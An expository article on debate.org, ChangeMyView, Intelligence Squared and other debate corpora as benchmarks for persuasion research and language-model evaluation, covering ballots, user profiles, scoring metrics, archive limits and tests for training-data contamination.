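# Online debate corpora as benchmarks for persuasion research: how to use their votes and user traits, and what limits them

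## What debate corpora record and why persuasion researchers use them

A debate corpus is a collection of debates with some record of how readers or participants responded. Researchers build these corpora from websites where members of the public argued in writing, and use them to study what persuades whom and, more recently, to test whether language models can tell. Much of this work uses debates from one site, debate.org. According to *PAKT* (2024), which describes a tool for analysing public deliberation, the site ran from October 2007 to June 2022 and closed for lack of activity. *A Corpus for Modeling User and Language Effects in Argumentation* (Durmus and Cardie, 2019) describes the copy that other researchers now use, which contains 78,376 debates with their votes, comments and user profiles. This corpus is usually called DDO, the users' abbreviation of "Debate Dot Org".

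### From challenge to ballot

*Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* (Durmus and Cardie, 2018) reproduces the first round of a DDO debate on the claim "Preschool is a waste of time" as its example of the format. The debater who defends the claim is called Pro, and the one who attacks it is called Con.

A debate of this kind began when one user posted a challenge with a title, the exact claim and any conditions, and a second user accepted it and took the other side. *Official Guide to Debating and Tournaments*, a handbook for newcomers by the debate.org users Bsh1 and Zaradi, recommends conditions that fix definitions in advance and ban new arguments in the last round, when the opponent may have no chance to reply. The debate then ran for one to five rounds, with one turn per debater in each. Roughly nine in ten debates had at least three rounds.

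Some rounds held no argument. If Pro had issued the challenge, the handbook advised Con to use round one only to accept, so that both sides would present their cases in round two and use the remaining rounds for rebuttal and summary. Researchers who want only the arguments therefore have to clean the text. For *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) removed greetings, round headings and appeals for votes.

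Voting opened after the last round and by default lasted a week. Any user of the site could vote unless the debaters had set a minimum rating for voters. The standard ballot had six fields, and voters could choose Pro, Con or a tie on each.

| Field | What the voter reports |
|---|---|
| Stance before | The side the voter agreed with before the debate |
| Stance after | The side the voter agreed with after the debate |
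| Conduct | The debater who behaved better |
| Spelling and grammar | The debater who wrote more correctly |
| Convincing arguments | The debater who made the more convincing arguments |
| Reliable sources | The debater who relied on the better sources |

A tie on either stance field means that the voter sided with neither debater. The site converted the other four answers into points, with convincing arguments worth the most. Voters could also write a "reason for decision". Some debates used a simpler ballot on which voters only selected a winner, so the votes in the archive do not all cover the same questions.

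### The user profile

Debaters and voters had profile pages where they could state their age, gender, ethnicity, education, income, occupation, political and religious ideology, and the party and president they supported. In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) give the example of a married man of 23 with some college education and an income below $25,000, who was libertarian in politics and agnostic in religion and answered "Not Saying" for ethnicity. Many profiles were less complete, and Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* that most of the demographic data in DDO is missing.

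Users could also state on their profiles where they stood on each of 48 "big issues", controversial topics that the site's editors had picked. The list includes abortion, the death penalty and gay marriage, as well as the estate tax, the gold standard and smoking bans. A few entries, such as Barack Obama and the Occupy movement, are now dated. For each issue the user could answer pro, con, no opinion, undecided or not saying. Users who chose "not saying" were withholding a view, while those who chose "undecided" or "no opinion" were reporting that they had none.

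DDO also includes each user's debates won and lost, votes, comments, poll answers and social connections. Researchers can therefore compare a voter's declared beliefs with those of the two debaters. Voters could make a similar comparison because they could see the debaters' profiles, so a vote may be a response to the person as well as to the text.

### Persuasion, stance, convincingness and quality

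To use the ballot, researchers need to distinguish four terms that people often conflate in everyday speech. A stance is a person's position on a proposition, whether for, against or undecided. Persuasion is the process by which a message changes a person's stance. Convincingness, as debate.org asked about it, is a voter's judgement of which side made the more convincing arguments. Rescala and colleagues note that scholars have variously defined argument quality as effectiveness on an audience, logical cogency, or a reasonable contribution to resolving a disagreement.

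An invented voter, Dana, has long thought preschool a waste of time and comes across the debate on that claim. Con cites several long-term studies. Pro offers anecdotes and is rude about Con's spelling, though Pro's is no better. Dana votes for Con on conduct, sources and convincing arguments, and marks spelling and grammar as a tie. Dana reports agreeing with Pro before the debate and still agreeing after it, perhaps because Pro overlooked what Dana considers the best reasons for the claim.

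This ballot counts as a success for Con if a researcher measures convincingness votes, but shows no effect if the researcher measures stance changes. If Con misreported the studies and Dana never looked them up, then Dana found a case convincing that was poor by any logical standard, and no field on the ballot would reveal it.

Across many voters, the two measures tend to agree. Durmus and Cardie found that, of the qualities voters rated, making more convincing arguments correlated most strongly with winning more voters over. But voters reported both stances on a form they completed after the debate, so the "before" answer, and therefore the measured change in stance, depends on their memory and candour.

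Dana's combination of answers also matters when the listener is a language model. Elbouanani and colleagues had models take part in political debates. At each turn, they recorded the model's stance on the proposition, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. They separately recorded whether its reply challenged, qualified, accepted or amplified the other speaker's argument, so that a model could accept an argument without being counted as having changed sides.

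### Three questions for a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with recorded answers and an agreed scoring method, which lets researchers compare models on the same task. In a benchmark built from a debate corpus, each item is usually a debate, a voter's traits, or both, and the answer comes from the ballot. Researchers have used DDO to study who argued better, what a given person believes, and whom an argument will persuade.

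To study who argued better, researchers combine the votes on a debate into a single winner label and have a model predict it. *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion* (2020) does this with the convincingness vote to test whether argument structure helps predict the winner. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) uses the same vote to score language models as debate judges. *GRASP* (2026) ranks arguments by how they interact with one another and uses the vote as an outside check on whether its score for structural strength also tracks what people found convincing. All three studies treat the result as a property of the debate and count the votes of individual readers like Dana only as part of the total.

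Researchers can also study what a given person believes without using the arguments. Malone and colleagues turned votes into statements such as "I disagree with the following: Climate change is a hoax". They ordered each user's statements by date, set aside the most recent fifth, and asked nine language models to predict the user's stance on those. The models received the user's demographics, the user's earlier statements, both or neither. The average macro F1, a score that gives equal weight to success on the "agree" and "disagree" cases, was 50.5 percent when the models knew nothing about the user and 57.8 percent when they had both kinds of information, a modest gain. Rescala and colleagues pose a similar problem for political debates, which is to predict from a voter's traits which side the voter agreed with before reading.

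The hardest question to define is whom an argument will persuade, and researchers have studied versions of it that are not equivalent. Durmus and Cardie selected debates between people of different religious ideologies, such as an atheist and a Christian. They kept only voters who shared one of those ideologies and had changed their stance, then predicted which debater had convinced them. Rescala and colleagues instead gave a model the debate and the voter's traits and asked which side the voter would agree with afterwards. Their task includes voters who never changed their stance, and a model could be right about those voters by guessing their prior opinions and ignoring the debate.

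### The attraction of recorded reactions

The direct way to test whether a text persuades is to ask people their stance before and after they read it. Rescala and colleagues object that for language models this means continual experiments on people, since each new model writes different arguments and needs fresh readers. Testing whether a model can recognise persuasive arguments is much cheaper, because readers have already voted and a new model only has to predict their votes. The study paid crowdworkers to predict 751 votes on 121 debates, and later researchers can reuse their answers as a human comparison. Recognising a persuasive argument is a different skill from writing one, so this test can replace new experiments only to the extent that models good at one are also good at the other.

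DDO also covers a range of topics that would be hard to reproduce. Its debates fall into 23 categories, including politics, religion, health and music. Malone and colleagues chose it partly because established surveys in their field focus on political and social beliefs, while debate.org users also took sides on questions such as whether bishops are worth more than knights in chess. The arguments are also real, in that people wrote them to beat opponents who replied.

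The debates are realistic, but nobody assigned the debaters to their topics or the readers to their debates. Elbouanani and colleagues point out that a speaker's politics, competence and rhetoric can all vary together with the topic and length of the debate. They reconstructed 5,376 debates from the archive as conversations with language models and found the models more receptive to left-leaning than to right-leaning speakers. To separate the effect of politics from these other factors, they also ran nearly 150,000 conversations with simulated speakers whose traits they could set one at a time.

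### How to read the scores

Accuracy is the share of items on which a model's answer matches the recorded one. It means little without a baseline such as random guessing, which scores 50 percent when the possible answers are Pro and Con, and 33.3 percent when a tie is also possible.

A stricter comparison is the majority-class baseline, the accuracy of a rule that always gives the most common answer. Of the 6,967 debates that *GRASP* retains, Con won 4,136, so a program that always answered "Con" would be right on 59.4 percent of them. A model with 60 percent accuracy would barely beat that baseline, but it would be a real improvement on the 50.91 percent that the corresponding rule scores in the sample of votes on political debates that Durmus and Cardie used. Rescala and colleagues use "majority" differently, for the share of individual voters who agreed with the majority verdict on their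 debate, which was 60.69 percent.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. It is the observed agreement minus the expected agreement, divided by one minus the expected agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Suppose two judges each answer "Pro" on 60 percent of debates and "Con" on the rest. By chance, they would agree on 52 percent of them (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If they actually agree on 76 percent, kappa is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

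Kappa can reveal differences between models that have similar accuracy. When Rescala and colleagues had four language models predict voters' pre-debate stances, the accuracies all fell between 41 and 43 percent, but kappa was below 0.2 for most pairs of models, so the models were often right about different voters.

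## Choosing a corpus by what its votes mean

Debate.org is one of several sources that record how people reacted to arguments. Its voters judged debates between two other users. On ChangeMyView (CMV), a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and mark the replies that change it. Intelligence Squared US, a series of live debates between experts, polls its audience before and after each event. Kialo, a website for structured debate, lets users rate individual claims. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, have also published the Internet Argument Corpus, a collection of forum discussions, and the Persuasion and Personality Corpus, which contains paid readers' responses to excerpts from those discussions.

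| Corpus | Who judges | What the judge reports | Information about the judge | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDO | Readers of other users' debates | Stance before and after; the better debater on four criteria | Optional profile, stances on big issues, activity on the site | 78,376 debates, 45,348 users, 199,210 votes, 606,102 comments |
| CMV, 2013 to 2015 | The person who posted the opinion | A delta for each reply that changed their view | The original post, but no traits | 20,626 discussions, 1,260,266 comments |
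| Intelligence Squared US | A live audience | For, against or undecided, before and after | The two votes | 118 debates |
| Internet Argument Corpus | Annotators | Topic, stance, agreement, sarcasm and nastiness of posts | Not relevant, as there is no audience vote | About 11,000 discussions, 390,000 posts |
| Persuasion and Personality Corpus | Paid crowdworkers | Stance on a sliding scale, before and after | Measured personality and prior stance | 637 people, 5,185 responses |
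| Kialo, 2020 collection | Users of the site | The impact of a claim, from 1 to 5 | No traits | 47,219 claims on 741 topics |

### DDO: third-party readers

A debate.org ballot compares two debaters, so a vote for Pro means that Pro did better than Con, even if both argued badly. Most debates also drew few voters. Durmus and Cardie's totals work out to about 2.5 votes per debate. Their study of what makes debaters successful required debates with at least five voters, a clear winner and at least three rounds with 20 sentences from each side, and only 1,635 of the 78,376 debates qualified.

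DDO is better suited than CMV to research that follows voters from debate to debate. *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022) uses a type of model from educational testing that estimates a characteristic of each person and each test item from the pattern of answers. Here the people are voters and the items are the two sides of each debate. The model needs many answers from each person, and DDO supplied about 60,000 data points from 1,131 voters on 6,320 debates, or dozens per voter. Many of those voters also had profiles. CMV has much less repetition per person, since the average poster started only about 1.5 of the discussions in the main training set.

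### CMV: the poster's delta

On CMV, the person whose view is being challenged judges the arguments. Posters must explain their opinion in at least 500 characters and respond to challengers promptly. When a reply changes a poster's view, the poster answers it with a delta (the character Δ) and explains how and why the view changed. A program called DeltaBot confirms the award and keeps a public tally for each user.

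*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) covers discussions on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum from its start in January 2013 to August 2015. Users award deltas to replies that changed their view, but the study counted only deltas from the original poster. Tan and colleagues valued the forum because several people try to change the same person's mind about the same opinion, and that person then identifies the replies that worked. They note that debate.org and CreateDebate, another debating site, lack this combination.

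Each pair consists of two replies to the same post, only one of which earned a delta. In one discussion, the poster argued that people should be free to drive at any speed as long as they are not reckless. One challenger asked who would define "reckless" and how courts and insurers would assign fault. Another argued that drivers can only react in time if they know roughly how fast everyone else is going. The two replies share much of their vocabulary, but only the second earned a delta. The task is to predict which reply in each pair did so, and random guessing scores 50 percent.

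To make a pair, Tan and colleagues started from a challenger who had won a delta and took everything that person wrote in that line of argument. They then searched the same discussion for the unsuccessful line of argument with the most similar opening reply. Their measure of similarity was the Jaccard index, which divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either:

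J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two replies with 30 distinct words each, 10 of them shared, would score 10/50, or 0.2, not counting very common words such as "the". The study dropped opening replies of fewer than 50 words, many of which only asked for clarification. It also required at least ten challengers in the discussion and at least three unsuccessful lines of argument before the poster's last reply. This left 3,456 pairs for training and 807 from later months for testing.

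Pairing controls for the poster, the opinion and, roughly, the subject of the reply, but not for length. Choosing the longer opening reply picked the successful one about 60 percent of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the longer reply cut to the length of the shorter one. Features that compared a reply's wording with the original post predicted success about as well after the cut. On the full opening replies, these features reached 65.1 percent accuracy, against 59.6 percent for a model that used only the words of the reply.

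Arrival order also varies within a pair. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. Order alone gave only 54.3 percent accuracy on the training pairs. The study makes no causal claims about any of its features.

A missing delta is harder to interpret than an awarded one. In about 70 percent of the discussions that drew a real effort at persuasion, the poster awarded none, but some of those posters may have become less certain without regarding their view as changed. Within a successful discussion, a reply may have gone without a delta because the poster never read it, or because someone else had already made the same point. The rule about the poster's last reply makes the first explanation less likely, since it ensures that the poster was still active after several failed attempts, but it does not ensure that they read the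 losing reply in the pair. The corpus also does not record any effect on silent readers. "Unsuccessful" in this corpus is therefore best read as "not credited by the poster".

Even when a poster gives a delta, it can also be hard to tell which comment earned it, because the delta may come several messages after the argument that mattered. Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, therefore counted all of the winner's earlier comments in the thread as having changed the poster's view. Even this generous rule yielded only 7,254 such comments among 864,890 on social and political topics. A model trained on the raw comments would be almost always right if it always answered "no delta", which is another reason to use balanced pairs.

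Dönmez and Falenska also had language models write new replies to CMV posts and showed them to crowdworkers beside human replies that had won a delta. In 83 percent of cases, the crowdworkers thought the model's reply was more likely to change the poster's view. But they were guessing about a poster who never saw that reply, so their judgments don't measure the same thing as a delta.

Researchers know little about the posters. Tan and colleagues tried to predict from the original post alone whether its writer would change their view, and their best models reached an AUC of 0.54. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen post whose writer changed their view above one whose writer did not, so 0.5 is chance. Human annotators did no better than chance at a paired version of the task. A later dataset, *Analyzing Persuasion Strategies of Debaters on Social Media*, covers 3,801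 CMV debaters, with their comments and a measure of how effectively they persuaded others. It is useful for studying persuaders but does not show what sort of people they persuaded.

### Intelligence Squared: the audience's two votes

Intelligence Squared US, now called Open to Debate, holds debates in which two panels of experts argue for and against a motion. Audience members vote for, against or undecided before the debate and again afterwards, and the organisers announce both results at the end. The side that gains more votes wins. If support rises from 40 to 45 percent and opposition from 35 to 43 percent, the opponents win with a gain of 8 points against 5, although more of the audience still supports the motion.

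Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017), in *Winning on the Merits*, assembled transcripts of 118 of these debates to predict the winner. The side in favour won 60 of them. The debates average about 17,500 words each, so the corpus has much text but only 118 outcomes. The speakers and audiences are also more educated than in most public debates, and Wang and colleagues warn that their results may not generalize.

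The winner depends on net gain, which can hide movement in opposite directions. Since 2012 the organisers have also published how many people moved between each pair of positions, and *Winning a Debate* analyses 88 debates with these figures. Before a June 2018 debate on the motion "Trigger Warning: Safe Spaces Are Dangerous", 57 percent of the audience was in favour, 25 percent against and 18 percent undecided. Support fell by one point and opposition rose by ten, so the opponents won. But the side in favour converted 44 percent of the people who began against the motion, while the opponents converted only 26 percent of those who began in favour. Because many more people began in favour, these rates mean that about 11 percent of the whole audience switched to supporting the motion and 15 percent switched to opposing it. In total, about a quarter of the audience changed sides, which the official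 result doesn't show.

In six of the 88 debates, the official loser had converted a larger share of both its opponents and the undecided. But neither rule measures skill alone. Counting converted shares favours the side that starts with more support, because a few converts make up a large share of a small opposing camp. A side that started with at least half of the audience nearly always won by that count. The official rule appears to favour the side that starts with less support. Opponents of the motion won six of the seven debates in which at least 60 percent of the audience began in favour, though seven debates are too few to show how large the bias is.

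In *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US*, Drutman (2016) looked at 119 debates. The winning side's share of decided votes rose by an average of 10.3 points, according to the version on Open to Debate's site. Open to Debate's profile reports that, on average, 32 percent of its audience change their minds. The two figures have different bases, so one cannot subtract them, but we would expect such a gap if many changes cancel out.

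### Do audience members misreport their first vote?

Intelligence Squared asks voters for their first stance before the debate, so unlike debate.org it does not rely on their memory. But voters have a reason to lie, because someone who supports the motion can add to its apparent gain by voting "undecided" or "against" at the start and "for" at the end.

In Marginal Revolution's *Debating Economics* (2009), the economist Alex Tabarrok argued that many people do something like this. He reasoned that if the two teams are equally good on average, an audience that arrives 30 percent in favour and 70 percent against, leaving aside the undecided, should on average leave with the same split. Instead, the less popular side tended to gain. Tabarrok considered whether larger camps have more weakly committed members to lose, but he preferred the explanation that many "undecided" voters already had a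 view. The number of undecided voters fell sharply in every debate, and he doubted that 30 percent of an audience could be truly undecided about whether it is wrong to pay for sex and that most of them would then make up their minds in one evening.

This is an inference from totals, and it has weaknesses. A person who leans slightly to one side may honestly choose "undecided" before the debate and feel able to commit after hearing the case. The pattern across topics also fits poorly with tactical voting. Drutman found that the advantage of unpopular positions was strongest in debates on science and technology and much weaker in those on politics and economics, where one would expect the most determined partisans. The economist Bryan Caplan, who had just won a debate under such a rule, made a related complaint on Econlib that a speaker whose position has no supporters at the start cannot lose,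 which would be true even if every voter were honest.

The Soho Forum, a separate debate series with the same rule, provides better evidence that people at least try to game such votes. *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*, by the forum's director, reports that one side in a December debate had proposed to its newsletter subscribers that they game the vote. That side won by 2.43 percentage points. Epstein had no evidence that the proposal affected the result, but the forum labelled the result "open to question". He believes that most people vote sincerely and that those who do not tend to cancel each other out, and he treats any margin under five points as a tie. By that standard, 14 of the forum's first 60 debates were ties.

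Misreporting by Intelligence Squared audiences is therefore plausible but unproven. Researchers can limit its effect by setting aside narrow wins, as Epstein does. For debates with data on how individual voters switched, they can also check whether their results hold without the voters who began undecided.

### Responses that researchers collected

The Internet Argument Corpus shows that a large archive of arguments is not necessarily a persuasion benchmark. UC Santa Cruz's *Updated Corpus* describes about 73 million words of political debate from internet forums, parts of which are annotated for features such as sarcasm and agreement. These labels describe the posts rather than their effect on readers, so researchers had to show the posts to people to measure that effect.

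Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017), in *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, did this with workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They first gave 637 workers a ten-item test of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Average scores were close to published norms. The workers then marked their stance on questions such as "Should the death penalty be allowed?" on a sliding scale. They read either a balanced summary from ProCon.org or a short exchange from the Internet Argument Corpus that earlier annotators had rated as strongly factual or strongly emotional, then answered the stance question again with the argument still on the screen. UC Santa Cruz offers the arguments, personality profiles and responses for download as *The Persuasion and Personality Corpus* (2017).

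The balanced summaries moved people more than emotional or factual exchanges did. People with extreme initial views moved less than the others, an average of 0.43 points compared with 0.51. Lukin and colleagues trained a model to sort responses into three equal-sized classes by the direction and size of the change. Adding all five personality traits raised its F1 score from 0.44 to 0.56 for emotional exchanges, from 0.46 to 0.49 for factual ones, and from 0.51 to 0.52 for balanced summaries. Personality seems to matter most for emotional arguments, at least in this sample.

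The study had no group that answered twice without reading anything in between. People rarely hit the same spot twice on a slider marked to a hundredth of a point, so some of the change in their answers is probably noise. The size of the changes is also hard to judge, because the paper describes a scale from −5 to 5 but defines extreme views by the ends of a scale from 1 to 5. Its table of average changes accounts for only 860 of the 2,000 responses to factual and emotional exchanges, so it is safer to recompute the averages from the data. Each worker answered within a single session, so the changes may not have lasted.

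### Kialo: ratings of single claims

A Kialo discussion is a tree that starts from a thesis, and every further claim supports or attacks the one above it. Moderators enforce a strict policy, so each entry tends to be a short argument that makes sense by itself. *GraphNLI* (2022) uses a snapshot from January 2020 with 1,560 discussions, half of which have 68 arguments or fewer. The snapshot contains the text, the structure of each tree, the "support" and "attack" labels and users' votes on each argument's impact.

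Kialo users rate a claim's impact on a scale from 1 to 5, according to *Exploring Discourse Structures for Argument Impact Classification* (2021). They can see the claims that lead from the thesis to the one they are rating, and *The Role of Pragmatic and Discourse Context in Determining Argument Impact* (2020) reports that the same claim can receive different ratings in different places. Kialo is therefore suitable for studying how context affects a claim's apparent strength, which is difficult with DDO, where voters judge whole debates. But only 19,512 of the 47,219 claims in the 2020 study had three or more votes, and "medium impact" was by far the most common answer. Impact votes also don't show whether the voter's stance changed, since a user may give a high rating to a claim that restates what they already thought.

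### Which corpus for which question

Size limits the choice of corpus because scores on a small one vary more by chance. If a benchmark has n independent items, each with two equally likely answers, a model that only guesses will score within about 1.96 × √(0.25/n) of 50 percent in 95 out of 100 trials. For the 118 Intelligence Squared debates, that margin is 9 percentage points, so a score of 58 percent is compatible with guessing. The margin is about 3.5 points for the 807 CMV test pairs and 1.2 points for the 6,320 debates in the DDO study of individual voters.

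DDO is the best choice for studying which debater readers preferred and how that preference varied with the readers' declared beliefs. It has the most voters with known traits, and many of them voted repeatedly. It is usable but weaker for studying changes of stance, because voters reported their earlier stance from memory.

The CMV pairs are suited to studying why one reply persuades a person when a similar reply does not. They cannot show which kinds of people a reply would persuade, and all the posters had invited replies that might change their minds. Because the text dates from before 2016, researchers can be confident that people wrote it, which matters when comparing human and machine arguments.

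Intelligence Squared fits questions about long, well-prepared debates and their effect on an audience as a whole. It has so few debates that it works better as a second test of a pattern found elsewhere than as the only benchmark for a model. The Persuasion and Personality Corpus comes closest to showing how a particular text affects a particular kind of person, since the researchers measured stance before and after reading and tested personality directly. But its arguments are only a few sentences long, so studying how personality affects responses to a full debate would require collecting new data.

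## Working from an archive after a platform closes or changes

Debate.org went offline on 5 June 2022, after several years of little use. That February the site held 81,800 debates, according to *PAKT*, only 3,424 more than the DDO copy made several years earlier. At its average pace before that copy, the site would have added that many in about six months. Because activity fell so far, DDO is nearly complete, with about 96 percent as many debates as the site held shortly before it closed.

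ChangeMyView is still open, but Reddit restricted access to its data in 2023. Researchers who use either source therefore tend to work from copies that are many years old.

### What remains of debate.org

Esin Durmus offers DDO for download as two files in JSON, a plain-text format that most programming languages can read. The file debates.json lists every debate under a unique name with the information collected about it, and users.json does the same for every user. Under the Creative Commons Attribution-NonCommercial-ShareAlike 3.0 licence, researchers may copy and adapt the data if they give credit and do not use it mainly for commercial gain. A company would need separate permission to train a commercial product on the debates. Anyone who shares an adapted version, such as a set of debates with new winner labels, must use the same terms.

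Two other partial copies of debate.org are in circulation. One, collected in 2017 for the argument search engine args.me, has 28,045 of the debates but no votes or user profiles. Shortly before the site closed, *PAKT* saved 24,646 answers from a different part of it, where users replied yes or no to a question and gave a short explanation. Only 7,001 of these answers have a user profile attached. A "debate.org dataset" without votes on debates probably comes from one of these two copies.

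### Checking which version one has

Published descriptions of DDO give different numbers of debates and votes. Durmus and Cardie counted 67,315 debates in their 2018 paper and 78,376 in 2019. *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion*, which Durmus and Cardie wrote with Jialu Li in 2020, gives 77,655 and does not explain the difference. Durmus and Cardie reported 199,210 votes in 2019, while Rescala and colleagues report 195,724 for the same numbers of debates and users. A third published vote count is 198,759.

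The debates also have two reported end dates. The description that accompanies the download gives November 2017, but Malone and colleagues, who link to the same download, give September 2018.

Anyone with the files can check the corpus's size and end date in a few minutes. The current version should have 78,376 entries in debates.json and 45,348 in users.json. Counting distinct titles would undercount the debates, because many can share a title such as "Abortion". Sorting the debates by date shows when the collection ends, and adding up the votes in each entry gives the total number of votes. If that total differs from the published ones, the most likely reason is a different rule for what counts as a vote, such as whether to include the simpler ballots on which voters only chose a winner. Researchers can also publish a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if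 any character in the file does. Two teams with the same checksum have the same data, even if their papers report different sizes.

Processed versions need more care, because similar numbers can refer to different things. Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024), in *A semantic embedding space based on large language models*, used DDO to map how beliefs relate. They report 197,306 votes by 40,280 users on 59,986 debate titles. This total is not a count of ballots, because they left out ties and counted each debater as a vote for the debater's own side. Malone and colleagues started from the same 40,280 users and report 192,307 statements of belief. After filtering, they give the number of statements as 119,118 in the text and 119,198 in a table. The table's figure must be right, since it equals the sum of their training and test sets.

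Part of that filtering would be hard to repeat exactly, because both teams used GPT-4 to discard titles that do not express a belief, such as "Batman or Superman", and its developer can change or withdraw the model at any time. Both teams have published their processed data, so a researcher who wants to compare a new model with their results should download those files rather than rebuild them from the original.

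### What closure takes away

The most obvious loss is new votes. Most debates on the site drew only a few voters, and a researcher who finds an interesting debate with two votes can no longer wait for more or invite other users to read it. Researchers can still show the text to new readers, as Rescala and colleagues did with crowdworkers recruited between December 2023 and March 2024. But those workers were paid to read the debates at least five years after they took place and had not chosen the topics, so adding their answers to the original votes would mix two different audiences.

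Researchers also can no longer check a record against the original page on debate.org. If a debate in the file has an empty final round, the debater may have forfeited, or the program that copied the site may have failed to read the page. Researchers can now check only if the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves copies of web pages, kept that one. For a large study, it is usually more practical to exclude doubtful records and then test whether including them changes the result.

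Researchers also can't ask the voters what they meant. A voter who marked a tie on "agreed with before the debate" may have been undecided or uninterested in the question, and a follow-up survey could have separated the two. This problem is partly due to the age of the data and would exist even if the site were still running. Reddit is still open, but Dönmez and Falenska had to rely on crowdworkers' guesses because nobody can now ask CMV posters what would have changed their minds when they wrote their posts.

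The beliefs in DDO date from 2007 to 2018 and will not be updated. Malone and colleagues warn that the connections between beliefs may have changed since then. The meaning of a single vote can also depend on its date. In 2010, an American who disagreed with "Gay marriage should be legal" was defending the law in most states. After the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in June 2015, the same answer was a call to reverse the law. It is therefore sensible to keep the date of each debate and give it to any model that predicts the votes, as Rescala and colleagues did in their prompts. Testing a model on DDO measures how well it predicts what these users thought then, and a poor score could partly reflect more recent opinions in its training data.

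### Reddit since 2023

Until 2023, researchers could get Reddit data easily. Many used Pushshift, an independent archive that continuously copied posts and comments and let people search them by forum and date. In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge heavy users of its API, the interface programs use to request its data. In May it cut off Pushshift's access, and Pushshift later reopened only to moderators approved by Reddit.

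Reddit's own interface lists only about the latest thousand posts in a forum. Without an archive like Pushshift, a researcher has no simple way to find every CMV discussion from 2014, even though most of them are still online. For a study of one forum, this limit is a bigger obstacle than price, because small amounts of non-commercial use remained free under the 2023 rules.

When users delete a comment, Reddit removes its text but keeps the replies, so a new copy of an old discussion will be missing arguments that an earlier copy has. Early copies have gaps too. Dönmez and Falenska lost about 2 percent of the posts and 5 percent of the comments in Tan and colleagues' corpus when they removed entries that were deleted, incomplete or no more than two words long. That loss is small for most purposes, but it could bias a study of failed arguments if people are more likely to delete comments that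 others attacked, and nobody can measure that from the remaining text.

These difficulties help explain why researchers still use CMV discussions from 2013 to 2015. The old corpus is free and already cleaned, and researchers can compare their results with many earlier ones. Its text is also certain to be human-written. Recent CMV discussions lack that certainty, because University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written replies there in an experiment that became public in 2025. DDO has the same advantage as the old CMV corpus, since even the later of its two end dates is four years before ChatGPT's release.

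### Whether models have already seen the debates

The age of these corpora also makes them more likely to be in language models' training data. Developers train models on enormous quantities of web text, and the debates were freely available for years, first on debate.org and Reddit and later in researchers' copies. Researchers call a benchmark contaminated if its text or answers are in a model's training data, because a good score may then partly reflect memorization.

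A model trained on a debate and its votes could recall the answer without judging who argued better. This is a real possibility with DDO because debates.json stores debates and votes together. Training on the debate text alone gives a model only a slight advantage, since it must still judge the arguments.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests how much prior exposure to test items can raise a model's score, although they were not studying contamination. They trained a small language model to recognise which beliefs tend to go together. Each item consisted of three statements drawn from DDO votes, and the model had to choose which of two was more closely associated with the third. It was right on about 95 percent of the items it had trained on and 67 percent of new ones, up from slightly below 40 percent on both sets before training. The gap of 27 points is probably much larger than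 contamination would produce in a general-purpose model, because this model trained specifically on such items, while a general-purpose model's training text might include a debate once among trillions of words.

Rescala and colleagues tested for contamination by giving 100 excerpts from the debates to GPT-4 to see whether it would reproduce the rest. It did not fully reproduce any of the samples, but they note that this is not enough to rule out contamination. If GPT-4 could reproduce a share p of all excerpts, the chance of seeing no success in 100 random attempts would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls below 5 percent once p is greater than about 3 percent. So, if the excerpts were a random sample, the result makes it unlikely that GPT-4 could reproduce more than about 3 percent of the material when prompted this way.

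Recitation on that scale would have little effect on the results. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share m of the debates and has an accuracy of s on the others. Its overall accuracy is then

A = m + (1 − m)s

GPT-4 picked the winner in 60.5 percent of debates. If it had memorized the results of 3 percent of them, its accuracy on the rest would have been 59.3 percent, about one point lower.

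The more serious weakness is that a model can retain information about a text without being able to reproduce it. GPT-4 might have retained the general course of a debate, or which side won, and developers also train chat models to avoid reproducing long passages word for word. The test did not cover votes or the other three models in the study. The prompts described the models as having no information from after the date of the debate, but this cannot remove what they learned in training.

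Better checks are available, and the most direct is to search the training data. Most developers keep theirs private, but the non-profit Allen Institute for AI has published the data behind its OLMo models. One of its collections, Dolma, includes Reddit posts from Pushshift, so anyone who tests an early OLMo model on CMV should assume that it was trained on the discussions. With such a model, researchers can look up each debate in the training data and compare scores on the debates that appear there with scores on the rest.

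If a model's training data is private but its weights are public, researchers can measure the probability it assigns to each text. A debate in the training data should get a higher probability than a close paraphrase. But paraphrases also differ in style, which can affect the probability whether or not the model was trained on the debate, so researchers usually repeat the comparison with similar texts written after the model's training ended. Another test uses the order of the entries in debates.json. One debate shouldn't help predict which comes next, so if the model assigns a much higher probability to the file's order than to random orders, it was almost certainly trained on the file.

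If a model returns only text, researchers can test whether it has memorized debate results by giving it the title, date and debaters' usernames, without the arguments, and asking who won. A model that hasn't memorized the results should do about as well as a rule that always picks the more common winner. If it does clearly better, researchers should swap the usernames between debates, because the model might have learned that a certain user usually won without memorizing any particular result. They can also reverse the claim and swap the names "Pro" and "Con" throughout a debate. A model that relies on the arguments should change its answer to match, while one that has memorized "Con won" may not.

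Malone and colleagues removed from each prompt any of the user's earlier statements that was nearly identical to one in the test, so that the prompt would not reveal the answer. The models could still have seen the answers in training, because both the earlier and the later votes had been online for years before the developers trained them.

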